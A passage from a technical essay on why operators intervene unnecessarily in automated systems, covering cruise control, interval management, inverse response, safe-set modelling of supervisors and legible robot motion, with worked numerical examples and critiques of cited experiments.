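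Later systems still did not respond to things that drivers can see. Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* (2019) describes tests of seven cars from two manufacturers. The cars' sensors could not detect anything past the vehicle immediately in front, whereas people look several vehicles ahead. A driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead expects to slow down, and may conclude that the cruise control has failed when it holds its speed.

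### When the controller uses information the operator cannot see

Adding relative speed improves the controller but can make some of its actions harder to explain. According to Fancher and colleagues, drivers can barely perceive relative speed until they are within about 100 feet (30 m) of the car ahead. At that distance, the smallest speed difference they can detect is about 4 mph (1.8 m/s).

The limit rises with the square of the distance if it depends on how fast the other car's image grows or shrinks. It would then be about 0.4 m/s at 15 m and 7 m/s at 60 m. In the worked examples, a driver would see immediately that the car pulling in was moving away, but might only just notice that the slower car was getting closer. So the unnecessary braking after a cut-in is more likely to make a driver distrust the automation, even though accelerating towards the slower car is far more dangerous.

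A cruise control that measures relative speed may also start slowing before the driver can tell that the gap is closing. In the 1995 trial, drivers looked around to find out why the car was slowing. Looking around seems to have been useful, because the cause was usually visible through the windscreen. Many of the first 35 drivers in the longer trial said the feeling of slowing kept them alert, according to the interim report *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (Fancher, Ervin and colleagues, 1997).

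Drivers could not see why the car accelerated slowly. The 1995 system never set its target speed more than 4 mph above the current speed, which kept the car from surging towards the vehicle ahead if the sensor lost it on a bend. A driver who had moved into an empty lane noticed only that the car was sluggish. Even so, drivers rated the acceleration 4.22 on average, on a scale from 1 (too slow) to 7 (too fast), so most of them did not mind much.

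The cars in the 1998 trial accelerated at only about 0.02 g at 60 mph, half the rate of ordinary cruise control, because of how the engineers had connected the system to the engine computer. One driver complained that the car "would slow down rapidly" on entering the passing lane. The researchers suspect that it was speeding up, but so much less than the driver wanted that it felt like slowing down. Operators may be mistaken even about the direction of a change the automation made, so their accounts are worth checking against recorded data.

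Pilots face a harder version of this problem in airborne interval management, in which a controller asks a crew to stay a set time behind another aircraft. Cockpit equipment uses the other aircraft's broadcast position and speed to calculate the speed the crew should fly. *A Pilot Decision Support Tool for Merging behind a Lead Aircraft* (Ivanescu, Shaw and colleagues, 2005) describes one such tool. For a spacing of 90 seconds, the tool starts from the speed the aircraft ahead was flying 90 seconds ago and adds a correction that spreads any spacing error over the time remaining.

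Suppose both aircraft are flying at 300 knots over the ground, 90 seconds apart, which is 7.5 nautical miles. The one in front suddenly slows to 200 knots. The tool does not yet instruct the crew behind to slow, because their aircraft should slow at the same place, which it will reach 90 seconds later. By then the distance has shrunk to 5 nautical miles. The tool now gives the instruction to slow to 200 knots, although the aircraft ahead has held a steady speed for those 90 seconds.

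Both the wait and the late command are correct, since 90 seconds at 200 knots is 5 nautical miles. But to a pilot watching the distance, the tool seems to do nothing while the aircraft get dangerously close, then issue a command for no reason. An earlier speed change would explain this behaviour, but a display of present positions does not show it.

No pilot in these studies is recorded as finding the commands inexplicable. In earlier real-time simulations, pilots liked having a suggested speed but complained about workload, because the tool tended to split one large speed change into several small ones. Ivanescu and colleagues therefore had the new version search the other aircraft's history for a speed change and suggest the whole change at once. In one simulated descent, this cut the number of speed changes from 18 to 5. A single large change is also closer to what a human pilot would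 do, so it may be easier to understand, but this part of the study used a computer model of a pilot rather than real pilots.

In *Evaluation of Flight Deck-Based Interval Management Crew Procedure Feasibility*, Wilson, Murdoch and colleagues tested a different version with 20 airline pilots in a simulator. This version suggested speeds by comparing how long each aircraft would take to reach a certain point. After four hours of training on site, the pilots received less than one speed command a minute and found the frequency acceptable throughout. They arrived within five seconds of the assigned spacing. These results support the procedure, but pilots can find the frequency of commands acceptable without knowing the reason for each one. The crews were also told to follow the commands whenever possible, so the experiment was not designed to reveal which ones they would have doubted.

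The right command can also depend on the type of instruction. *Flight Test Evaluation of the ATD-1 Interval Management Application*, by Swieringa, Wilson and colleagues, reports tests of several types with three aircraft over 19 days. Under a "capture" instruction, the equipment corrects a spacing error immediately, while under a "cross" instruction it only has to correct the error by the time the aircraft reaches a named point. A crew that is 30 seconds too close may therefore get a large speed change under "capture" and a small one under "cross". A pilot who has forgotten which instruction is in force could mistake either response for a fault.

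The same equipment also lacked some information that pilots could have. Controllers sometimes slow an aircraft to fit the arrival schedule, but they had no way to send the revised plan to the equipment on board, so the equipment estimated arrival times from the published speeds. Swieringa and colleagues expected this missing information to affect performance, and flew the leading aircraft on delayed profiles to reproduce the problem. A pilot who heard the controller slow the aircraft ahead could have good reason to doubt the next speed command.

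### When a correct action looks wrong at first

In some systems, a correct control action can look like a mistake even when the controller and operator have exactly the same information. The classic example is controlling the water level in a steam generator. In many nuclear power stations, this is where hot water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. The controller adjusts the flow of feedwater into the generator to keep the level between two limits. If the level is too low, the water may not cover the tubes that carry the hot water from the reactor, and if it is too high, water can get into the steam going to the turbine.

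The boiling water is full of steam bubbles, which take up space. Extra feedwater is cooler, so some of the bubbles collapse when it arrives. The level falls at first, even though the steam generator now holds more water, and only later starts to rise. The reverse happens when the turbine draws more steam. The pressure drops, the bubbles grow and the level rises, although the steam generator is losing water. Control engineers call this an inverse response.

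A simple model gives an idea of the timing. Suppose that an increase in feedwater eventually raises the level by 1 mm a second, but that collapsing bubbles lower it by up to 40 mm, with most of that happening in the first 10 to 20 seconds. The change in level after *t* seconds, in millimetres, is then

*t* − 40(1 − e^(−*t*/10))

The level falls for about 14 seconds, to 16 mm below where it started, and takes 39 seconds in total to return to its starting point. Real steam generators vary, and these numbers are only an illustration.

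An operator who sees a low water level, watches the automation add water, and then sees the level fall further will naturally conclude that the controller is working backwards. If the operator takes over and reduces the feedwater, the level rises for a while because there are more bubbles again, so the wrong action seems to have worked. By the time the level falls for lack of water, the operator may well blame something else. This is worse than an ordinary unnecessary intervention, which leaves the operator's beliefs unchanged.

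Unlike the flaw in the distance-only law, this dip cannot be removed by changing how the controller adjusts the feedwater. Adding water more gently makes the dip shallower, but the level takes longer to recover. The designer can, however, tell operators how long the dip should last. In the example, operators have good reason to suspect a fault if the level is still falling after 30 seconds, but not after 10.

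Robot swarms can behave in a similar way. Each robot follows simple rules based on what its neighbours are doing, so a new order takes time to spread and the group can look disorganised until it settles. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when a swarm does better if the operator waits a while before giving the next order.

Suppose an operator has told a swarm to gather and now wants it to move off. One robot is 40 m from the others and approaching at 1 m/s, and the robots can pass on orders up to 25 m. If the operator gives the order after 10 seconds, that robot is still 30 m away and does not receive it. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the whole swarm leaves together.

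Let *T*(*d*) be the total time until the swarm reaches its goal if the operator waits *d* seconds before giving the order. The swarm shows neglect benevolence if *T*(*d*) is less than *T*(0) for some delay *d*. The designer can look for this in simulation by giving the same order at different times and comparing the results. The rough calculation of when to step in, which weighed an unnecessary intervention against a miss, included only two options, stepping in immediately or not at all, but for a swarm like this the best choice may be to step in later.

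Waiting to take over can also be risky, as the 1998 cruise control trial may show. NHTSA compared how hard drivers braked when they took over from adaptive and ordinary cruise control. Above 55 mph, with a vehicle ahead, braking harder than 0.175 g was almost five times as common with the adaptive system. The researchers suggest drivers were waiting to see whether the adaptive system would deal with the situation, and had to brake harder when it did not. They warn that the drivers, roads and traffic may have differed between the two systems, so this is only a plausible explanation.

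An operator can safely wait only while the system is in its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a collision or some other forbidden state. A designer who tells operators to wait should therefore check that waiting is safe. In the slower-car example, a driver who waited five seconds to see whether the distance-only law worked would have crashed by then.

### A checklist for reviewing a control law

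An engineer can do most of this review with a list of the controller's inputs and a simple simulation.

1. **Compare the information.** List everything the control law uses, and everything the operator can see, hear or feel at the time. Include the operator's own plans, such as an intention to change lanes.

2. **Look for visible things that the law ignores.** For each one, find a realistic situation in which it would change the right action. If there is one, consider changing the law before changing the display or the training.

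3. **Calculate the first command, then keep going.** Run the simulation for at least one full cycle of any oscillation. After the cut-in, the distance-only law's smallest gap came 17 seconds later, long after the braking that would have worried the driver.

4. **Find where the commands disagree.** Compare the law with a reference law that uses everything the operator can see, and mark the situations in which one would speed up and the other slow down. Use field data to estimate how often they occur.

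5. **Check what people can perceive.** An operator will not object to an error in closing speed that is too small to notice, even if it is dangerous. These errors need an engineering fix, because nobody is likely to report them.

6. **Explain each hidden input in one sentence.** For example: "You are slowing down because the aircraft ahead slowed down here 90 seconds ago." Then check whether the operator could work this out from the window or the display. If the command depends on an instruction or a mode, include that in the sentence.

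7. **Test for responses that start in the wrong direction.** Make a sudden change to each control in the simulation. If the result moves the wrong way first, record how far it goes, when it turns round and when it gets back to where it started.

8. **Delay the operator's correction.** Simulate a likely intervention immediately, and again after several different delays. If waiting gives a better result, work out how long the operator can safely wait.

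9. **Go to the limits.** Check what happens when the system runs out of braking, loses its sensor or reaches its minimum speed. The cruise control in the 1998 trial switched itself off below 30 mph, even if it was still slowing down behind another car, and some drivers found this unsettling.

10. **Show the results to operators.** Use the most frequent and most dangerous situations from the review as events in the elicitation procedure. Some actions that look wrong on paper will not bother them, and they will probably object to others that the engineers thought were obvious.

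## Predicting when an operator will intervene without need

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* gives a way to calculate how close to an obstacle a robot can get before the person watching decides that it has failed. A review of the control law lists actions that may look wrong, but it doesn't show this distance. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, assumed that operators judge danger much as a good safety controller does, but with an inaccurate idea of how the robot moves. A designer who can estimate that idea from past interventions can predict where operators will intervene unnecessarily.

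### Which states are safe

Two numbers describe the state of a robot driving straight at a wall: its distance from the wall, *d*, and its speed, *v*. The forbidden states are those in which it has hit the wall. If it can brake at up to 2 m/s², it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, which is 4 m at 4 m/s. A robot travelling at that speed 3 m from the wall has not hit it yet, but can no longer avoid a collision.

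Engineers find these states by working backwards from the forbidden ones. The resulting set, which includes the forbidden states themselves, is called the backward reachable set, and everything outside it is the safe set. A thesis by one of the researchers, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020), gives the example of a vehicle between two walls, which has to slow down as it approaches either one.

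The value function, *V*, measures how much room the robot has left. Here it is the distance that would remain between the robot and the wall if the robot braked as hard as it could from now on:

*V* = *d* − *v*²/4

At 4 m/s and 10 m from the wall, *V* is 6 m. The safe set contains every state in which *V* is zero or more.

For other machines, the engineer first chooses a function *l* that is negative in the forbidden states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. *V* is then the lowest value that *l* will reach if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances, such as wind or a slippery floor, are as bad as the engineer allows for. A computer finds it by solving

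min { *l*(*x*) − *V*(*x*, *t*), ∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *u* of min over *δ* of ∂*V*/∂*x* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *δ*) } = 0

where *x* is the state, *u* the control, *δ* the disturbance and *f* the dynamics, meaning the rate at which the state changes. The calculation works backwards from a final time at which *V* equals *l*. The equation covers two cases. If the robot is already as close to the obstacle as it will get, *V* equals *l*. Otherwise *V* stays constant while the controller does its best against the worst disturbance. The braking robot fits this: at 4 m/s its distance from the wall shrinks by 4 m every second, and under full braking its stopping distance shrinks at the same rate.

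A "minimally invasive" safety controller lets the robot do whatever its task requires while *V* is above zero, and applies the best avoiding action when *V* reaches zero. The robot in the example would drive toward the wall at full speed until it was 4 m away, and then brake.

The boundary depends on which disturbances the engineer includes. A slippery floor that cuts the braking to 1.6 m/s² moves the boundary from 4 m to 5 m. It also depends on the accuracy of the calculation, which becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested methods that learn an approximate safe set for 15 systems. The best method labelled unsafe states as safe at an average rate below 1.2 per cent on every system. Another classed every state of three systems as unsafe, which makes its safe set useless for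 a robot that has to move. An engineer should therefore check the safe set before deciding that an operator intervened without need.

### An operator with the wrong dynamics

The Berkeley model, called the noisy idealized supervisor, treats the operator as a minimally invasive controller too, one who lets the robot work and intervenes at the edge of what they think is safe. But the operator calculates safety from their own mental model of the dynamics, so they have their own value function, *V*ₛ, and their own safe set.

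The model also assumes that operators step in when *V*ₛ falls to a margin *μ* rather than to zero, because they may want some room to spare. Their reactions and their view of the scene vary, so each judgement adds a random error to that margin, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.

Suppose an operator thinks the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² and wants a margin of 1 m. Their value function is *d* − *v*²/2. At 4 m/s they expect the robot to need 8 m to stop, so on average they step in when it is 9 m from the wall. The robot would have braked by itself at 4 m. For the 1.25 seconds it takes to travel from 9 m to 4 m, the robot is safe but appears to have failed to detect the wall.

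An unnecessary intervention occurs in that gap, where the robot has left the operator's safe set but is still inside the true one. At that point, *V*ₛ is at or below *μ*, *V* is still above zero, and the robot has detected the obstacle. The gap grows with speed, from 1.25 m at 1 m/s to 5 m at 4 m/s, so an operator who rarely interferes with slow robots may often interfere with fast ones.

An operator can also overestimate how well the robot brakes and intervene too late. An operator who thinks the robot can brake at 4 m/s² expects it to stop in 2 m, and with a 1 m margin would step in at 3 m, when a collision is already certain. The researchers excluded this case by assuming that operators never let a robot leave its true safe set. That is reasonable for a model of unnecessary interventions, but a designer can't assume it of real operators.

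The researchers based the model on studies suggesting that people predict how objects will move by running a rough mental simulation. They did not try to show that operators calculate reachable sets, and the model's predictions can be useful even if operators don't.

### Estimating the operator's safe set

The designer needs a record of the robot's state each time the operator stepped in, and a library of possible beliefs about the dynamics. Each belief has its own value function. For each one, the designer calculates the value at each of the *n* interventions, then finds the mean and variance:

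*μ* = (1/*n*) Σ *V*ⱼ  and  *σ*² = (1/*n*) Σ (*V*ⱼ − *μ*)²

The mean estimates the operator's margin, and the variance estimates their inconsistency. The likelihood of the data under a given belief about the dynamics is (2π*e*σ²)^(−*n*/2), so the best-fitting belief is the one with the smallest variance. The designer therefore looks for the version of the dynamics in which the operator seems to intervene with about the same margin each time.

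Here are five made-up interventions by the operator with the braking robot, and the value of each under three possible beliefs. The last three columns are in metres.

| Speed | Distance from wall | Brakes at 2 m/s² (true) | Brakes at 1.5 m/s² | Brakes at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| 2 m/s | 3.2 m | 2.20 | 1.87 | 1.2 |
| 3 m/s | 5.3 m | 3.05 | 2.30 | 0.8 |
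| 4 m/s | 9.4 m | 5.40 | 4.07 | 1.4 |
| 5 m/s | 13.1 m | 6.85 | 4.77 | 0.6 |
| **Mean** | | 3.75 | 2.83 | **1.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | | 2.07 | 1.36 | **0.28** |

The operator seems erratic when judged by the robot's true dynamics, stepping in with anywhere from 1 to 7 m to spare. If the operator believes the robot brakes at 1 m/s², the same interventions are consistent, with values of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The data are about 21,000 times more likely under that belief than under the true dynamics.

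The designer can now make the robot act before the operator does. If the robot starts to brake when *V*ₛ reaches the mean of 1.0, it will be too late about half the time, because about half of all interventions come before that point. Adding two standard deviations raises the level to 1.0 + 2 × 0.28, or about 1.57, and covers more than 97 per cent of interventions if the errors follow a normal distribution. At 4 m/s, the robot would then start braking 9.6 m from the wall instead of 4 m.

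The researchers also proved that if the robots always turn exactly at the edge of the operator's safe set to avoid obstacles they have detected, and the operator makes no random errors, the operator will never intervene unnecessarily. A robot that had detected the obstacle would have turned at the edge, so a robot that crosses the edge can't have detected it.

The method needs interventions from varied situations. If all five had happened at 4 m/s, each belief about braking would have shifted all the values by the same amount, leaving the standard deviation unchanged. The designer could not have told an operator who underestimates the brakes from one who just wants a lot of room. The value functions should also use the same scale, because a function that produces smaller numbers will have a smaller variance whether or not it fits better.

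Another drawback, Scobee points out, is that interventions only provide information when the operator already thinks things are going badly. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by asking people to demonstrate what they consider too close. In one example, a person moves their arm around a stationary robot holding a cup of coffee. The system learns a boundary from these demonstrations and from examples of safe behaviour, and blocks any action that would take the robot across it.

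### The 2018 experiment

The researchers tested the model with 12 people aged 18 to 29, using simulated cars that travelled at a constant speed and could only steer. Each participant first drove a car by keyboard for one minute to learn how it turned. They then watched scenes in which a car headed for an obstacle, and chose when to step in to avoid a crash. The library contained cars with different maximum turning rates. For one participant the best fit was a rate of 0.75, while the true rate was 1, so this person apparently expected the car's tightest turn to be a third wider than it was.

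In the main task, participants watched a team of cars crossing the screen among ten obstacles. The cars detected and steered round obstacles 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent of the time, a car would crash unless the participant clicked on the obstacle to remove it. *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that participants lost as many points for a crash as they earned for a successful delivery, and half as many for removing an obstacle. A new obstacle appeared whenever a participant removed one, so participants couldn't clear the screen.

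The cars followed one of three avoidance rules. Under the standard rule, they turned at the edge of the true safe set. Under the learned rule, they turned at the participant's own average boundary. Under the conservative rule, they used the true dynamics but treated each obstacle as twice its real size, so they stayed farther away from it.

The researchers predicted the results from the earlier scenes, in which participants had intervened 440 times. If a participant intervened before a rule would have turned the car, that intervention would probably have been unnecessary in the main task.

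| Avoidance rule | Interventions before the car would have turned | Predicted rate | Average unnecessary interventions per trial | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55% | 7.31 | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37% |

The rates are percentages of the standard rule's rate. Both the learned rule (*p* = 0.0328) and the conservative rule (*p* < 0.01) led to significantly fewer unnecessary interventions than the standard rule. The difference between the learned and conservative rules was not significant.

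Participants did not trust the learned rule significantly more than the standard one (*p* = 0.21). They also showed no preference between the learned and conservative rules (*p* = 0.8). The researchers had expected them to prefer the learned rule because its detours were shorter for 9 of 11 participants. They suspect that people cared more about being able to tell what the cars were doing than about short routes.

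### How far the experiment supports the model

The experiment is good evidence that cars that turn earlier provoke fewer unnecessary interventions, and that the model roughly predicts the size of the effect. It is much weaker evidence that learning each operator's beliefs is worthwhile, because using a wide berth for every operator worked at least as well.

The comparison was not quite fair to the learned rule. Because the cars turned at the participant's average boundary, the model predicted that they would turn too late about half the time. McPherson admits that this still caused some unnecessary interventions. Turning two standard deviations earlier would probably have prevented most of them, but also made the detours longer. A better test would compare the number of interventions under a learned rule and a general one with the same average detour.

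The successful predictions are also less impressive than they look. The figure of 220 for the learned rule was calculated rather than counted. It is half of 440, which follows from turning the cars at the average boundary. The conservative rule was a stricter test, and participants made almost 30 per cent more unnecessary interventions under it than predicted.

The sample was also small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust or preference. The statistics correspond to 11 people rather than 12, apparently because the researchers dropped anyone whose estimated boundary would have let the cars get too close. Dropping overconfident participants means the results apply only to operators who are too cautious. The researchers counted collisions, but the paper does not give the figures for each rule, so it's unclear whether fewer unnecessary interventions came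 with more misses. No replication appears to have been published.

The results suggest a benefit beyond saving effort. If participants had stepped in at the same points in the main task as in the earlier scenes, and had caught every car that failed to detect an obstacle, 78 per cent of their interventions would have been unnecessary under the standard rule, 67 per cent under the learned rule and 51 per cent under the conservative rule. Had the learned rule turned the cars two standard deviations earlier, only about 8 per cent would have been unnecessary. A car that had not turned by the time the operator would step in would then almost certainly have failed, so the operator could intervene with confidence.

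### Whether to change the machine or the operator

The researchers did not tell any group of participants how sharply the cars could turn, or give any group more than a minute's practice, so the experiment can't show that changing the cars works better than teaching people what the cars can do. Teaching could in principle have worked very well in this task, because participants removed the obstacle rather than steering the car. Someone who knew the true boundary could have waited for a car to cross it and then clicked to remove the obstacle, though they would have had very little time. An operator who could only brake or steer the car could not wait that long.

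Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, treat the choice as a trade-off between two costs. Their example is a robot searching a damaged building for a commander whose map is out of date. The robot's best route goes through walls that have collapsed, and makes sense to the commander only after three corrections to the map. Alternatively, the robot can clear some rubble and take a longer route that needs only one correction. Their planner chooses the plan with the lowest total of

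number of corrections + *k* × extra cost of the plan

where *k* is the weight the designer gives to efficiency. They then had 27 people judge whether routes on maps like these were the best available, with the option of asking for an explanation.

| Plan | Average corrections needed | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person would expect | None | 16 |

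Meeting people's expectations completely almost tripled the cost. With these averages, the expected plan is best only if *k* is below about 0.13, the robot's own plan is best above 0.5, and the compromise is best in between. This calculation counts only the length of an explanation and, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, leaves out the effort of understanding it.

Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan matched their map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to the scoring, which encouraged caution. Even so, matching an operator's expectations probably won't remove all doubt, because people can't always work out what they should expect.

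The strongest reason to fit the machine to the operator is that it works immediately and requires nothing from them. This matters most when the designer can't train the people concerned, such as pedestrians near a delivery robot. The operator's boundary may also reflect a preference rather than a mistake. Someone can understand how a robot moves and still want it to keep hot coffee well away from their arm, and Yang and colleagues deliberately respect such wishes even when the expected harm is low. Giving every operator a wide berth also requires no data on individuals and still works when a different operator takes over.

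One argument against fitting is that the behaviour the operator expects may be inefficient for the robot or, as *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) warns, impossible. A robot that has to pass through a narrow gap can't stay far from both sides. Fitting may also leave the operator's false belief in place. An operator who has only ever seen the robot brake early has no reason to think it can brake late. If something runs out and the robot has to brake hard at the last moment, the operator is likely to intervene, possibly at the worst time. This follows from the model, because the operator's safe set has not changed, but the experiment did not test it.

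Correcting the operator's expectations avoids these problems, and it is the only acceptable choice when the operator overestimates the robot, because fitting the robot to those expectations would make it brake too late. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best one in that model too. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with maps in which people understood explanations of this kind and thought them necessary. Those people had time to think, but an operator watching a fast robot may have about a second. Operators may also be unable to apply what they have been told, like the pilots with inert knowledge, who could state a rule but not use it.

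Another option is for the robot to behave as the operator expects while trust is low, then switch to more efficient but more surprising plans once the operator is watching less. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Trust-Aware Planning*, which models an operator who checks the robot less often, and stops it less readily, as trust grows. The approach saves effort for both robot and operator, but it is a risky way to reduce interventions. The operator has learned to trust behaviour that the robot no longer shows, and is less likely to be looking if it fails.

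It is often best to correct the operator's belief about the dynamics and have the machine allow for any remaining caution. If the operator in the braking example learns that the robot can brake at 2 m/s², their average boundary at 4 m/s moves from 9 m to 5 m. The robot needs 4 m to stop, so the extra metre is the operator's margin. Their random errors will probably persist too. A robot that starts braking at 5.6 m would cover both. Without the correction, it would have to start at 9.6 m. The designer can check whether the correction worked by estimating the operator's safe set again from new interventions.

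Where a wide berth takes little extra space or time, using the same one for every operator is simpler than estimating each operator's boundary. Learning individual boundaries makes more sense where space or time is tight and the same few people supervise the machine every day. McPherson's later work instead explores motion that shows, well before the robot reaches the operator's boundary, that it has detected the obstacle.

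Most later research on robot learning instead uses interventions to train the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several systems that store human takeovers as examples of what the robot should have done. It goes further by having a software agent decide when to intervene, with the person as a backup. Training on takeovers works well if the person was right to step in, but otherwise the robot learns to avoid states that were safe. It would therefore be sensible to compare each takeover with the true safe set before training on it.

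## Changing how the automation moves so that its purpose shows

A robot that turns only at the edge of the operator's safe set gives no sign before then that it has detected the obstacle. McPherson notes that five of the 11 boundaries fitted in the 2018 safe-set experiment reflected a preference for gradual turns that begin early. An operator who sees the robot turn away while it is still far from the obstacle has less reason to step in. Designers can therefore look for motions that show what the robot is doing as well as getting it to its goal.

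Predictability is how well a motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can work it out from the motion.

### Reaching for one of two objects

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain the difference between predictable and legible motion with a robot reaching for one of two objects that are close together. Someone who knows the robot is reaching for the right-hand object expects its hand to go straight there, so a straight reach is predictable. But for much of the way, that reach looks almost the same as a straight reach for the left-hand object. Swinging the hand out to the right first is less predictable but more legible, because an observer can tell much sooner where it is going.

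To put numbers on this, they assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Every motion has a cost, such as its length, and the observer thinks a motion less likely the more it costs, in proportion to e^(−cost). Partway through a reach, the observer can work out how big a detour the hand would be making if a given object were the goal:

detour = cost so far + lowest cost to finish − lowest cost from the start

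The probability of that goal is proportional to e^(−detour), multiplied by how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand.

Suppose the cost function is the length of the path in centimetres. Two cups stand 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 6 cm to the left of centre and one 6 cm to the right, and the robot wants the right-hand one. A third of the way along a straight reach, the hand is 40.2 cm from the right-hand cup and 40.8 cm from the left-hand cup. An observer who began undecided would give the right-hand cup a probability of 64 per cent. If the hand has instead swung out to 10 cm right of centre by that point, it is still 40.2 cm from the right-hand cup but 43.1 cm from the left-hand one, and the observer would give the right-hand cup a probability of 95 per cent. The swing makes the whole reach only 2.3 cm longer.

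Dragan and Srinivasa score a reach by averaging the probability of the true goal from start to finish, with more weight on the early part. A program then adjusts the path little by little to raise the score. The sideways swing results from this calculation; they did not program the exaggeration in. With two goals and the cost function they used, though, a wider swing always raises the score a little more, so the path can widen without limit. They therefore cap the path's cost.

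### What observers made of it

They first tested these ideas online with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers drew the reach they expected, then rated how well each video matched it. The predictable reach scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. Other viewers stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. The legible reach averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of reach explained only about 2 per cent of the variation.

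HERB was an exception, because viewers found its legible reach at least as predictable as the direct one. Five more people, asked what they expected HERB to do, gave five different answers. One thought its big hand would come round from the right to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The calculation depends on a cost function that captures what the observer expects, but these five people had no shared expectation for it to capture.

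A second experiment, with 297 people watching the dot, tested how much exaggeration is useful. Legibility rose until the cap on cost reached 40, in the units of the calculation, then levelled off, with no significant fall even at 320, the highest cap. Most people who saw the widest path had answered almost immediately, before its strange middle part, so the researchers showed 90 others the first half of a path and asked them to predict the goal. Those shown the widest path were less confident than those shown the path capped at 40, and believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither object. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for confidence, which does not fit its test statistic and is probably a misprint.) An operator who concludes that a robot is heading for none of its possible goals may well think it has failed, so too much exaggeration could cause unnecessary interventions.

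In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues moved from videos to a real robot. Eighteen people worked with it to fill tea orders. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one in order to fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with predictable motion, legible motion and "functional" motion, which came from a standard planner that avoids collisions but can take a strange route.

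When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one in 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The time to complete the order did not differ significantly, partly because some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check. When the cups were far apart, legible motion gave no advantage, because a direct reach was already clear enough.

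Of the three motions in this experiment, the functional one is closest to automation that an operator can't explain. Some participants thought the robot was searching, or picking a cup at random, and one said that it had "tricked me". A couple of people rated this motion the most intelligent of the three. But the planner took no account of the participant. This is clearer evidence than the pilot studies provided that people read intentions into a machine, although it consists of remarks by a few people in a small group.

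### Whether predictability and legibility conflict

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) called legibility and predictability "fundamentally different and often contradictory properties of motion". Lichtenthäler and Kirsch, in *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability*, concluded instead that the properties are "coherent". They showed 16 people simulated videos of a robot crossing a person's path in an office with three tables. Partway through each video, participants said which table the robot was heading for and how it would change direction. Depending on the navigation method, they were right about the table 67 to 83 per cent of the time and about the direction 44 to 69 per cent of the time. Correct answers to the two questions were weakly correlated (0.16).

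The correlation is weak support for the conclusion, since one measure accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other. The participants also had to predict the robot's direction without knowing its goal, whereas Dragan's definition of predictability assumes that the observer knows the goal. Anyone who picked the wrong table would probably predict the wrong turn too, which alone could produce the correlation. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch describe the work as a pilot study. They suggest that the results differ because Dragan's group optimised motion for one property at a time, while their own study compared ordinary navigation methods.

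Another of their results may be more useful to a designer. People who predicted the direction correctly tended to rate the robot as safer, more comfortable and more reliable (correlations of 0.23 to 0.28). Predicting the table correctly made no significant difference to these ratings.

The tea experiment suggests that ratings can also blur the distinction. Participants' ratings of predictability and legibility were correlated at 0.91, and they tended to rate the legible motion as slightly more predictable than the predictable one. Dragan and colleagues then asked 16 other people to imagine the reach they expected and choose the video that matched it better. These people did not have to guess which cup the robot was reaching for, and they chose the predictable motion about 70 per cent of the time. People who need to know the robot's goal seem to feel afterwards that they had expected the motion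 that helped them.

### Motion as evidence for one explanation over another

Someone supervising a robot usually knows where it is going but needs to know whether it has detected the obstacle in its way. McPherson's thesis, in chapters based on a 2021 paper with Shankar Sastry, extends legible motion to questions like this.

The observer weighs two hypotheses. Under the default hypothesis, the robot is minimising a cost *J*0 that takes no account of the obstacle. Under the true hypothesis, it is minimising *J*1, which does. For any motion *u*, the observer's probabilities are

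P(*u* | default) = e^(−*J*0(*u*)) / *Z*0  and  P(*u* | true) = e^(−*J*1(*u*)) / *Z*1

The normalising constants *Z*0 and *Z*1 make the probabilities of all possible motions add up to one. They are very hard to calculate, because each one is a sum over everything the robot could do. But the strength of the evidence for the true hypothesis is the ratio of the two probabilities:

(*Z*0 / *Z*1) × e^(*J*0(*u*) − *J*1(*u*))

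The ratio *Z*0/*Z*1 is the same positive number for every motion, so it does not affect which motion gives the strongest evidence. The designer can drop it and minimise *J*1 − *J*0. The most informative motion has a low true cost, *J*1, and a high default cost, *J*0.

That motion may be wasteful, so McPherson adds *α* × *J*1 to restore some efficiency. The robot then minimises (1 + *α*)*J*1 − *J*0. Because a signal is most useful early on, the designer can start with a small *α* and increase it as the robot gets closer to finishing.

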